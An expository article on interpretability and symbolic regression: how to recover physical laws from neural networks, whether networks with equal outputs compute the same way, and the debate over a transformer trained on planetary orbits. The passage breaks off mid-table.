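Using the network raised the number of equations found from one to two with noisy data, but lowered it from three to two with clean data. The lost equation contains the term λψ, which averages only 0.045. After training on noisy data, the network yielded 2.006 − 3.67φ − λ, where the slightly smaller constant makes up for the missing λψ.

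For dφ/dt with noise, the correct formula, λ(χ − φ), was on the Pareto front, but PySR gave its highest score to a longer one, roughly (1.13 + χ)(χ − φ). Someone who did not know the answer would probably have chosen the longer formula. The researchers also supplied λ as an input, although it is a function of ψ and φ. Without it, PySR found only the equation for dχ/dt, even in clean data.

The benefit may have little to do with what this network learned. PySR needs rates of change, and calculating them from noisy readings magnifies the noise, as it does for SINDy. Any smooth curve through the readings would reduce this problem, so the natural control is to smooth the data with ordinary curve fitting and run the same search. The comparison also favoured the network because it had trained on twelve changes of food, while the direct search used data from only one.

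### Matching gradients instead of values

Cranmer and colleagues could fit formulas to message values because small messages are linear transformations of forces. Most internal quantities are less constrained. Suppose a network sorts the states of a spring into high and low energy using one internal number z, called a latent variable. z could equal the energy E, but E³ or e^E would work just as well, because the next layer can adjust its threshold. The latent variable is therefore defined only up to an invertible transformation. A search on the values of z would have to find both the transformation and the energy, and the combined formula might be too long to find.

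Sebastian Wetzel's method avoids this by comparing gradients, as AI Feynman 2.0 does when it looks for a function through which all the inputs act. If z = T(f), where f is the quantity of interest and T is an unknown invertible function, the gradients of z and f lie on the same line. The method therefore scales both gradients to length 1 and searches for a formula f whose gradient lines up with that of z at every sampled state.

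Suppose a network has learned z = (x² + v²)³ for a spring with position x and velocity v. At x = 1 and v = 2, z is 125 but x² + v² is 5, so comparing values would rule out the simpler formula.

| Function | Gradient at x = 1, v = 2 | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z = (x² + v²)³ | (150, 300) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| x² + v² | (2, 4) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| x² + 2v² | (2, 8) | (0.24, 0.97) |

The gradient of x² + v² matches, unlike that of x² + 2v². Once f is known, plotting z against f shows T.

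The method needs at least two inputs, because with one input all gradients lie on the same line and every formula passes. If a network spreads two quantities over two latent variables, each latent variable's gradient is a mixture of the two quantities' gradients, so the search has to match the plane that the two latent gradients span.

An untrained copy of the network is a good control. If its gradients do not line up with those of f, the match in the trained network must come from training. The training labels may still have forced that match. If states are labeled by energy, any accurate classifier has to follow the energy at the boundary between the classes, so matches far from the boundary are more informative.

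Gradient matching could also help settle what happened in Bukowski and colleagues' experiment, where a network trained to output a constant along each trajectory showed almost no correlation with the energy. Correlation compares values, so it can miss a quantity that depends on the energy in a complicated way. If the network's gradients lined up with those of the energy, it had learned a conserved quantity in an unfamiliar form; otherwise, it had not learned one.

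## Why equal outputs do not settle how a network computes

Suppose PySR had returned 1/r² from Vafa and colleagues' network, and the formula had matched the network's forces on every orbit they tried. The formula would be faithful to the network's behaviour, but it might still lack explanatory faithfulness, because the network might compute the forces through different steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines explanatory faithfulness by how closely an explanation's intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs.

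Different procedures can compute the same function. For example, to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one program might add them one at a time and another might calculate 100 × 101/2. Both return 5,050, but only the first computes the partial sum 1,275.

### Three ways to continue an oscillation

An undamped oscillator, such as an ideal mass on a spring, has position x = A·cos(ωt + φ), where A is the amplitude and the phase φ sets the starting point in the cycle. Suppose we read its position at intervals Δt with ωΔt = 0.5, and the first two readings are 1 and 0.8776. At least three methods give the next reading.

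- **Recurrence.** Use x(t+1) = 2cos(0.5)·x(t) − x(t−1). This gives 2cos(0.5) × 0.8776 − 1 = 0.5403.
- **Position and velocity.** Let u be the velocity divided by ω, which is −0.4794 at the second reading. The next position is cos(0.5)·x + sin(0.5)·u = 0.5403, and the next u is cos(0.5)·u − sin(0.5)·x.
- **Amplitude and phase.** Fit a cosine curve to all the readings so far. Here A = 1 and φ = 0, so the next position is cos(1) = 0.5403.

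The three methods make the same predictions for every error-free oscillation of this frequency, but they store different quantities, so an input error affects them differently. The table shows their predictions after six readings, one of which is 0.1 too high. The correct prediction is −0.9900. The second method takes each position from the readings but carries its velocity forward from step to step.

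| Method | What it stores | Error in latest reading | Error in first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | two positions | −0.8145 | −0.9900 |
| Position and velocity | one position, one velocity | −0.9022 | −1.0493 |
| Amplitude and phase | a curve fitted to all readings | −0.9590 | −1.0245 |

An error in one reading stops affecting the recurrence after two steps. Its effect on the stored velocity fades gradually, while its effect on the fitted curve lasts but is reduced by the other readings. A behavioural test can therefore distinguish these methods if it includes inputs that a real oscillator would never produce.

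For some pairs of methods, no input will do. Consider a variant of the recurrence that stores the latest change in position, d, instead of the previous position:

new d = d − 0.2448x

new x = x + new d.

The number 0.2448 is 2 − 2cos(0.5), and replacing d with x(t) − x(t−1) turns this rule back into the recurrence. The two give the same output for every input, corrupted or not. But the variant looks more like physics, with a pull towards the centre that changes a velocity. To tell them apart, we have to interfere with what they store. If we reset the stored number to zero after the readings 1 and 0.8776, the recurrence returns 1.5403 and the variant returns 0.6627. (A later section describes a search for methods of this kind inside a transformer trained on oscillators.)

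### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that had learned to add modulo 59, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. The networks they compared placed the numbers around circles and gave the right answer every time, but appeared to use two different algorithms.

The **Clock** algorithm adds angles. Each hour on a 12-hour face is 30°, so 10 + 3 becomes 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, and the answer is 1. To add angles, a network has to multiply coordinates, because cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β.

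The **Pizza** algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3, this midpoint lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30°. For 5 and 8, which have the same sum modulo 12, the midpoint is at 195°, and doubling gives 390°, which is also 30°. A network can do the doubling without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. But the method fails for numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. The networks handle these cases by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

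A network gives each candidate answer c a score and picks the highest. For inputs a and b and a circle with spacing w, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It shrinks the scores for some pairs, but the right answer still scores highest unless the factor is zero.

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to classify two networks. One was an ordinary transformer, whose attention mechanism adjusts the weight each input gets and can be used to multiply. The other had fixed attention weights.

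| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the two inputs' positions. It should be 1 for the Pizza, because only the midpoint matters and moving either point affects it equally. Distance irrelevance divides the variation in the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a − b by the overall variation in those scores. It should be low for the Pizza, whose extra factor depends on that difference.

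In the third test, they kept only some of the circles. With a single circle, the fixed-attention network reached only 32.8% accuracy and failed completely at certain differences a − b, as the Pizza predicts. The Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in this network's output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

The first two tests use scores or gradients, not just final answers. These networks give the same answers but different scores, so someone who recorded only the answers could not have told them apart.

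Later researchers dispute whether the two algorithms are different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the trained networks and examined groups of neurons instead of single ones. In both networks, the inputs to each group they examined formed a flat disc, as expected from the Pizza. They concluded that both designs use the same algorithm and that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally. In hundreds of new networks, neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance always separated the two designs.

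However, average gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between the designs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks respond to a + b as the Clock requires. Their evidence suggests that the designs do differ, but less than Zhong and colleagues thought. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still cites the pair as two algorithms.

Even if the Clock turned out not to exist, networks that give the same answers could still differ internally. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that received the two numbers' coordinates side by side instead of added together. Its neurons' inputs lay on a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions instead of a disc.

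### The same picture from different neurons

For most networks, nobody can check the output on every input. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, avoided this problem by studying networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the whole function. Their main example came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. They took a network that had evolved there to draw a skull and trained a second network with the same design to copy the picture.

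The evolved network and its copy produce skulls that look identical. In the evolved network, many neurons have activation patterns that are symmetric from left to right, like the skull, but in the copy, symmetry seems to appear only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network often produces an orderly change, such as a taller mouth, while changing one in the copy just distorts the skull.

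Kumar and colleagues argue that a network's internals matter even if the skull image it produces looks right. Learning changes weights, they reason, so a network whose weights control meaningful features should learn new things more easily. The skull experiment doesn't test this, because it changes the weights by hand.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a penalty to training that favours activations with simple, regular patterns. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly produced nearly the same picture as one trained normally, but had more regular internals. With the same kind of penalty, a transformer learned to solve unseen problems in division modulo 97 in about one-twelfth of the training steps it otherwise needed. This shows that the penalty can speed up learning, but not that the regular patterns are the reason.

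### When behaviour carries no evidence

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two networks that a whole class of experiments cannot distinguish. One is a recurrent network, in which signals can loop back, with four noisy units that each turn on when an odd number of their inputs are on. The other is a chain in which signals travel only one way. Two time steps after any input, both networks have exactly the same probability of producing each output.

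An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output at that delay will therefore learn nothing about which network it is, even after a million trials. If the experimenter also records one internal unit, it takes about 17 trials to identify the network with odds of 20 to 1. If all four are recorded, about four trials are needed for the same odds.

He and colleagues generalise this with a quantity D\*. It is the average evidence per trial, under the best plan of experiments, that separates the actual network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If D\* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, any procedure that is sure to establish it eventually, with an error rate of at most α, needs an average of at least

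ln(1/α) / D\*

trials. If D\* is 0.18 and α is 5%, for example, the minimum is about 17.

They also proved that, for any recurrent network and any chosen delay, there is a feedforward network that behaves identically at that delay. The match holds only for that delay, and a different measurement may distinguish the two networks, so the theorem applies only to particular kinds of experiment.

Ordinary training can also produce networks that behave similarly but differ internally. He and colleagues examined ten versions of Pythia-160m, a small language model, trained identically except for the random seed. The models were tested on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". All ten completed such sentences with 91–99% accuracy. The researchers then used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of attention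 heads (components that move information between words) that carried the answer. The set contained one head in two versions, two heads in four versions and three heads in three versions. In the remaining version, the smallest set they found had five heads.

These results are weaker evidence than the constructed pair because the models have similar accuracy, not identical outputs. Still, the accuracy score barely reflected the differences between them. In one version, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% late in training, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%.

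### Matching the network but missing the signal

A model can closely match a network's outputs and still miss the part of them that matters. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model, called a surrogate, to the network's predictions and another directly to the costs.

| Model | R² against the true costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
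| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The small part of the network's output that the surrogate missed could contain the network's whole advantage over the direct linear model. That advantage was only 0.09, and the surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, which many people would consider a good explanation. Some loss was unavoidable, because no linear surrogate can beat the best linear model fitted directly to the same data.

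The size of the drop to 0.67 is odd, though. If all three scores came from the same data and exact least-squares fits, a simple linear correction would raise the network's own R² to about 0.98. Part of the drop probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models.

In a second experiment, on house prices, Eshbaugh trained a network on areas with middle incomes. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions about equally well in those areas and in the areas with the highest incomes, with an R² of around 0.65. But it predicted actual prices worse than the network in the middle-income areas and better in the highest-income ones. As with Cranmer and colleagues' dark matter formula, an explanation of a network can make better predictions than the network where the two disagree.

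### When the function is enough

A network's outputs can sometimes reveal a lot about its weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) concerns networks built from units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum. Two changes never affect what such a network computes: reordering the units in a layer, and multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For many of these networks, no other change preserves the function, and one can often work out the weights from inputs and outputs, apart from their order and scale. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) looks for conditions that guarantee that the function determines the weights, apart from these two changes.

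This is evidence that behaviour can sometimes determine mechanism. But it requires knowing the kind of network and the exact function, and some networks have further equivalents that compute the same function. A formula from symbolic distillation usually matches the network only approximately, on a limited set of inputs. Even knowing every weight may not reveal the algorithm, since researchers had all the weights of the modular-addition networks and still disagree about which algorithm those networks use.

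Many uses of a recovered formula don't require knowing the network's algorithm. An engineer who wants to replace a slow network with a fast formula needs the two to agree on the inputs that will occur. An astronomer can test a law of gravity recovered from a network on new orbits without knowing how the network worked.

Two descriptions of a network can also both be true when they are at different levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical implementation. They place explanatory faithfulness at the algorithm level. "This network adds modulo 59" is true at the first level whichever algorithm the network uses.

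An algorithm can itself be described at several levels. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one strategy, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each group of neurons adds support to some of the possible answers, and the right answer is the one with the most support overall. This description applies however each group computes its support.

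Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tested whether internal activations can reveal such differences of degree. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its entries. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all more than 96% accurate, and measured how similar their activations were, allowing for linear transformations. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Sun and Toneva argue that whether two networks share an algorithm depends on the chosen level of detail.

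Whether the oscillator methods count as the same also depends on the question. The recurrence and its variant carry forward the same information, because anyone who knows the latest position can use the previous position to calculate the change, or the change to calculate the previous position. But they differ in whether they store a velocity.

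## The dispute over a transformer trained on planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues reported in 2025 that a transformer could predict planets' positions almost perfectly without having learned Newton's law of gravity. In February 2026, two groups offered different explanations. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argued that the network's activations had contained the force all along, but that the test had damaged the network (*The Observer Effect in World Models*). Liu and colleagues argued that the network had a poor map of space, and that a few changes to its design would make it learn forces.

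The groups also measured different things. Vafa and colleagues studied a network's outputs after further training, Internò and colleagues studied activations before that training, and Liu and colleagues mostly studied new networks trained on simpler data.

### Near-perfect predictions

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in sequences of planetary positions. The training data contained 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence described one simulated solar system with up to ten planets, which did not pull on one another, and gave positions at intervals of either a week or six months. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 AU (1 AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun) and was rounded to one of 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide.

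The transformer's predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Compared with a baseline that leaves each planet where it is, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

Many different functions can fit a small set of examples, and a model's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to learn functions of the Newtonian state: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Their inductive bias probe tests this in three steps:

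1. Make up 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the label is a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
2. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Give all the copies the same new orbits, and compare their outputs for each pair of orbits.

The score for a pair of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is

Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(xᵢ)), m_D(xⱼ))].

Here m_D(x) is the output for x from the copy trained on dataset D, E_D is the average over datasets, and ℓ is the squared error. The function h can convert one output into the other, but Vafa and colleagues did not convert the outputs for orbits, so the score is the negative of the average squared difference between the two outputs.

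Suppose two orbits have reached the same state, and three copies output 1, 4 and 2 for one orbit and 3, 4 and 0 for the other. The score is −(4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about −2.7. A model that used only the state would give identical outputs for both orbits and score 0.

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues calculated the same score, I\*, for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. They then grouped the pairs by I\*:

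IB(s₁, s₂) = average of Î over all pairs with s₁ ≤ I\* ≤ s₂.

If the transformer extrapolated like the oracle, plotting its average in each group against the oracle's would give a 45-degree line. The actual plot was far from that line. The transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

An advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on how a network encodes the state, because it uses only the network's outputs. But those outputs come from copies that have been trained further, so the result describes what the network tends to learn next and may not reveal everything the activations contained before that training.

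A network may also keep only as much of the state as its original task requires. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained one to output the whole board, it often produced an incorrect board that had the same legal next moves as the true one.

### Five formulas from one network

Vafa and colleagues ran two tests with forces. In one, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict force vectors for the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. Its predictions at the other positions were poor.

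In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to output only the size of the force, using about 9,000 systems of one star and one planet. They then ran PySR on five random samples of 1,000 outputs each, calling each sample a galaxy. In the formulas, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's, and each formula may have a constant in front.

| Sample | Formula for the force |
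|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The oracle for this test used the forces from the two training examples with the most similar true states. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's outputs in all five samples, so the search could find the law when the outputs followed it.

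These formulas describe the forces that the fine-tuned network output, not the internal steps it used to compute them. They also don't describe anything the original network did, because it output positions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set, so PySR was fitting the same function each time. More likely, this function has no good short formula, and PySR returned a different bad one for each sample. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. If m₁ is in solar masses, as in the simulations, the second formula is nearly constant, at about 0.54.

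The task was also harder for the transformer than for the oracle. The oracle received each planet's mass directly, while the transformer saw only positions, which rarely reveal the mass because it has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses. This transformer did no better on the inductive bias probe, and PySR returned m₁·e^(−r), which at least falls with distance.

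Another difficulty is that, with the ranges of masses and distances in these simulations, the strongest force is roughly two billion times the weakest. Fine-tuning minimised the squared error, which a few very strong forces could dominate. The oracle avoided this problem because it copied values from neighbouring examples. Lemos and colleagues, whose graph network did yield Newton's law, used logarithms of force and distance. Repeating the transformer test with logarithms would show how much of the failure comes from the wide range of forces.

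Neither difficulty applies to the direction of the force, which always points from the planet to the star. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested predictions of this direction with new transformers of about the same size, trained on 100,000 orbits. They fine-tuned each with 25 known forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match perfectly.

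With ordinary next-position training, the average cosine was 0.337, equivalent to an error of about 70° in the direction of every force vector. Giving positions relative to the star and adding a training loss that made the activations change predictably over time raised it to 0.544. Each figure comes from a single pre-training run. The result supports the finding that accurate prediction prepares a model poorly for learning forces, but it also shows that the outcome depends on how the designers represent positions.

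### Reading the force from frozen activations

Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network's weights fixed. They trained a linear probe to predict the force from the activations entering the tenth of the transformer's 12 blocks. The table compares the probe with other methods on 50 sets of orbits under conditions absent from training.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
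|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Small neural network on frozen activations | 0.88 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The comparison with raw positions matters because a linear probe can't calculate a force from positions by itself, so the network's layers must have done part of the calculation. This is good evidence that something close to the force is present in the network.

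It is weaker evidence for an inverse-square law. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 10, for example, 1/r and 1/r² have a correlation of 0.96. A probe could therefore reach 0.91 by reading out almost any quantity that falls steeply with distance.

Internò and colleagues then ran PySR on the probe's outputs. The best formula was

F ≈ 0.1/r² + sin(…),

where they treat the sine as leftover noise and don't print its contents. But a sine can be as large as 1, while 0.1/r² is only 0.1 at r = 1 and 0.001 at r = 10. Unless the sine stays very small, it will swamp the inverse-square term. The formula they print also lacks the product of the masses. Another formula on their list, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes gravity stronger with distance. By the standard used for other searches, this is not a recovery of Newton's law.

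### How fine-tuning may have done damage

Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the weights in the deeper layers by about 10%. Among the neurons that changed most, the highest correlation with the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. They conclude that fine-tuning erased the network's representation of distance, so it could no longer express an inverse-square law. This conclusion is too strong, because a drop of 0.15 leaves much of the correlation in place and other neurons may also encode distance. Training a new linear probe for distance on the fine-tuned network would be a more direct test.

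Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow data, because every star in their fine-tuning set had a mass of 1. That explanation fits Vafa and colleagues' test with force arrows, which used our solar system and so had only one star. It doesn't explain the five strange formulas, which came from systems with star masses between 0.5 and 5. Yet they use the first of those formulas, with its constants rounded, as their example of what narrow fine-tuning produces.

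The data may also account for part of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05. Internò and colleagues trained the probe on 10,000 examples from the same broad range of systems as the original training. Fine-tuning only the last layer scored just 0.65, which suggests that the narrow fine-tuning data did harm even when the earlier layers were unchanged. A fairer comparison would use the same examples for both methods.

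Their experiments with fluids show that fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. They trained networks to predict the next moment of a simulated supernova, and all of them did badly. Probes on the frozen activations correctly reflected this, predicting the energy of the gas with a correlation of about 0.2 and an average error of 140%. After the whole network was fine-tuned, the correlation rose to 0.71 and the error fell to 18%. Those scores alone could suggest that the original network had learned about energy, when it had learned this during fine-tuning.

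This is a strong argument against using fine-tuning to measure what a network already contains. It is a weaker objection to the original study, because Vafa and colleagues set out to test how a model adapts to new tasks, which is what someone planning to fine-tune a model needs to know.

### A kinetic term in an internal energy law

Two other fluid simulations gave better results. In a simulation of turbulent gas, PySR derived E ≈ 1.48P from the probe's outputs, where E is the internal energy per unit volume and P is the pressure. The correct law for this gas is E = 1.5P.

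The formula is accurate, but it is little evidence of what the network learned. Pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the network only had to pass it on. The probe on raw inputs scored much worse, but it had a separate weight for each variable at each location, 65,536 in all, whereas the probe on activations used the same weights at every location and summed the results. A raw-input probe built the same way would only need to multiply the pressure by 1.5 to get the current energy, which is one step before the target energy.

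In a simulation of a red supergiant star, the formula was

E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv_r²,

where ρ is the density and v_r is the speed of the gas towards or away from the star's centre. Internò and colleagues call the extra term a correction for kinetic energy. But the target was internal energy, which excludes the energy of the gas's overall motion. Kinetic energy per unit of volume is ½ρv², so the extra term looks like part of a different quantity.

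They defend the term because it has the right units, but this is not independent evidence, since their search penalised formulas with the wrong units. Besides P, the natural way to build an energy per unit of volume from the available variables is density times speed squared. The term may have appeared because the fastest-moving gas was also unusually hot, or because it compensated for errors in the probe. Fitting a formula directly to the true internal energy would help identify the term's source. If the kinetic term disappeared, it would have come from the network or the probe.

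### A coarse map of space

Liu and colleagues looked for a problem earlier in the network. The transformer turns each of the 7,000 bins into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings are initially random, so those of two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

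The released network learned this only roughly, so a linear probe for the coordinates reached an R² of just about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate distances reliably, and so can't calculate gravity.

The transformer's predictions suggest that it has more precise coordinates than the probe recovered. For bins spread evenly from −50 to 50 AU, the probe's R² of 0.86 means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. The transformer predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999, which it could not do without better information. The precise coordinates must therefore be in a form that this probe missed, perhaps a nonlinear one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Later layers may convert them into a form that is easier to read, which would explain why Internò and colleagues could obtain the force at the tenth block.

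The map could still make forces harder to learn. To study this, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves and varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The results closely followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33/D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Extra data helped less in larger experiments, so using fewer bins was more effective.

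Another remedy is to use continuous coordinates instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attributed this to small errors that grew as the network took its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the network tolerate such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

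### From ellipses to forces

Even with continuous coordinates, the activations did not match the force closely until Liu and colleagues limited the context length, the number of past positions the network could see. They trained new transformers with different context lengths on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun with GM = 1. They then probed for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse (the lengths of its axes and a vector pointing along the long axis).

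| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the short-context network computes forces, as in Newton's mechanics, and that the long-context network fits ellipses, as in Kepler's laws. The change between the two methods was gradual. The long-context network also made better predictions, probably because using many positions averages out noise.

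The scores show a clear difference between the two networks' activations, but both contain both sets of quantities to a large degree. With GM fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine both the force and the ellipse, so a network that represents one may also make the other fairly easy to read.

The short context doesn't rule out Kepler's method either. When GM is known, two positions a known time apart are enough to work out the whole ellipse. A network could do that and then predict later positions along the ellipse.

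There is also a way to get a high score for the force without calculating it as a separate step. For small time steps Δt, the force per unit of mass is approximately

(**r**_next − 2**r**_now + **r**_previous)/Δt².

This is a weighted sum of three positions. The network receives two of them and predicts the third, so a linear probe could combine them into a force however the network made its prediction. For a circular orbit of radius 1 with the time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, the approximation is off by only 0.3%. It would be much worse for the most elongated orbits in their data, where a planet passing the sun can travel several times its distance from the sun in one step. As a control, one could fit the same probe to the three true positions, without the network. If it scored well below 0.999, the shortcut could not explain the result.

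The finding may not transfer directly to the original problem. When star masses vary, two positions give the velocity but not the strength of gravity, so a network needs at least three positions to predict the next.

A later paper, *JEPA-Anything* (2026), describes a model trained on simulated orbits. The model's internal frequencies f depended on the size of the orbit, a, as f ∝ a^(−1.4991), very close to the exponent of −1.5 in Kepler's third law. This match doesn't show that the model calculates a force, because the orbits in the data already have these frequencies, and any model that tracks the orbits accurately is likely to contain them too.

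The main findings of the 2025 and 2026 studies can therefore all be true. The original transformer may encode the force, narrow fine-tuning may make it hard to recover, and a shorter context may make the encoding more precise. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have replied in print to either 2026 paper. None of the three studies changed the internal value of the force to see whether the predicted position moved, so none establishes that a network uses that value to make its predictions.

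### A kicked orbit

Ordinary orbits are a poor test of whether a long-context network relies on an ellipse, because fitting an ellipse and calculating forces give the same predictions. Changing the input could at least test whether the network relies on the ellipse from before the change.

Some orbits fit more than one force law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares inverse-square gravity with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If both have a strength of 1 at distance 1, they produce exactly the same circular orbit at that distance, and we can't tell which force is acting however long we watch. But an object released from rest at distance 2 accelerates inwards at ¼ under gravity and at 2 under the spring-like force.

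The following experiment is an illustration that applies the same idea to a trained network. Start with a planet on a circular orbit with GM = r = 1, so its speed is 1. After 50 positions, suddenly increase the speed to 1.1 without changing the direction. The semi-major axis a, which is half the length of the ellipse, follows from

v² = GM(2/r − 1/a).

This gives 1.21 = 2 − 1/a, so a is about 1.27. The planet now takes about 42% longer to complete an orbit. The table shows its distance from the sun after the kick, along with the distance under the spring-like force.

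| Time since kick | Old circle | New orbit, gravity | New orbit, spring-like force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 1.004 | 1.004 |
| 0.4 | 1.000 | 1.016 | 1.016 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.093 | 1.072 |
| 2.0 | 1.000 | 1.277 | 1.083 |
| 4.5 | 1.000 | 1.532 | 1.096 |

We would give the network the 50 old positions and a few positions after the kick, and have it predict the rest. If it fits one ellipse to the whole history, its predictions should start near the old circle and move outwards as we supply more new positions. If it calculates the force from the latest positions, its predictions should follow the new orbit almost immediately.

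A sudden kick never occurs in training, so a bad prediction might only mean that the network handles unfamiliar input poorly. To check this, we could supply only the positions after the kick, which lie on an ordinary ellipse within the range that Liu and colleagues used for training. If the network predicts well from these positions, but its predictions drift towards the circle when we put the positions from before the kick back in, those earlier positions are causing the error.

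The original transformer's bins are too coarse to show the kick reliably after one week. On an orbit like Earth's, the extra speed moves the planet only about 0.012 AU further in that time, slightly less than the width of one bin. The test would therefore need several weekly positions after the kick, or a larger change in speed. The old circle also reveals the mass of the star, which a network that used Newton's method would need, so the test should include enough new positions to determine the mass without the old ones.

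If the network's predictions followed the new orbit, that would show that it responds to the planet's current motion, but it might still be fitting an ellipse to the last few positions. Drifting towards the old circle would not prove that it fits ellipses, because a network trained on noisy positions might calculate forces but estimate the velocity by averaging over many steps, including some from the old circle.

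## Presence, recoverability and use

A linear probe predicted the force from the orbit transformer's activations with a correlation of 0.91, but no formula search on that network returned a clean version of Newton's law. A search can also return a law whose quantities a probe cannot find.

For example, suppose a mass on a spring has energy E = ½(x² + v²). We apply a linear probe for E to four hypothetical networks, then run a search that may use addition and multiplication.

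| Activations | Formula sought | Energy present? | Law recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one unit equals E | the unit's value, from x and v | yes | yes |
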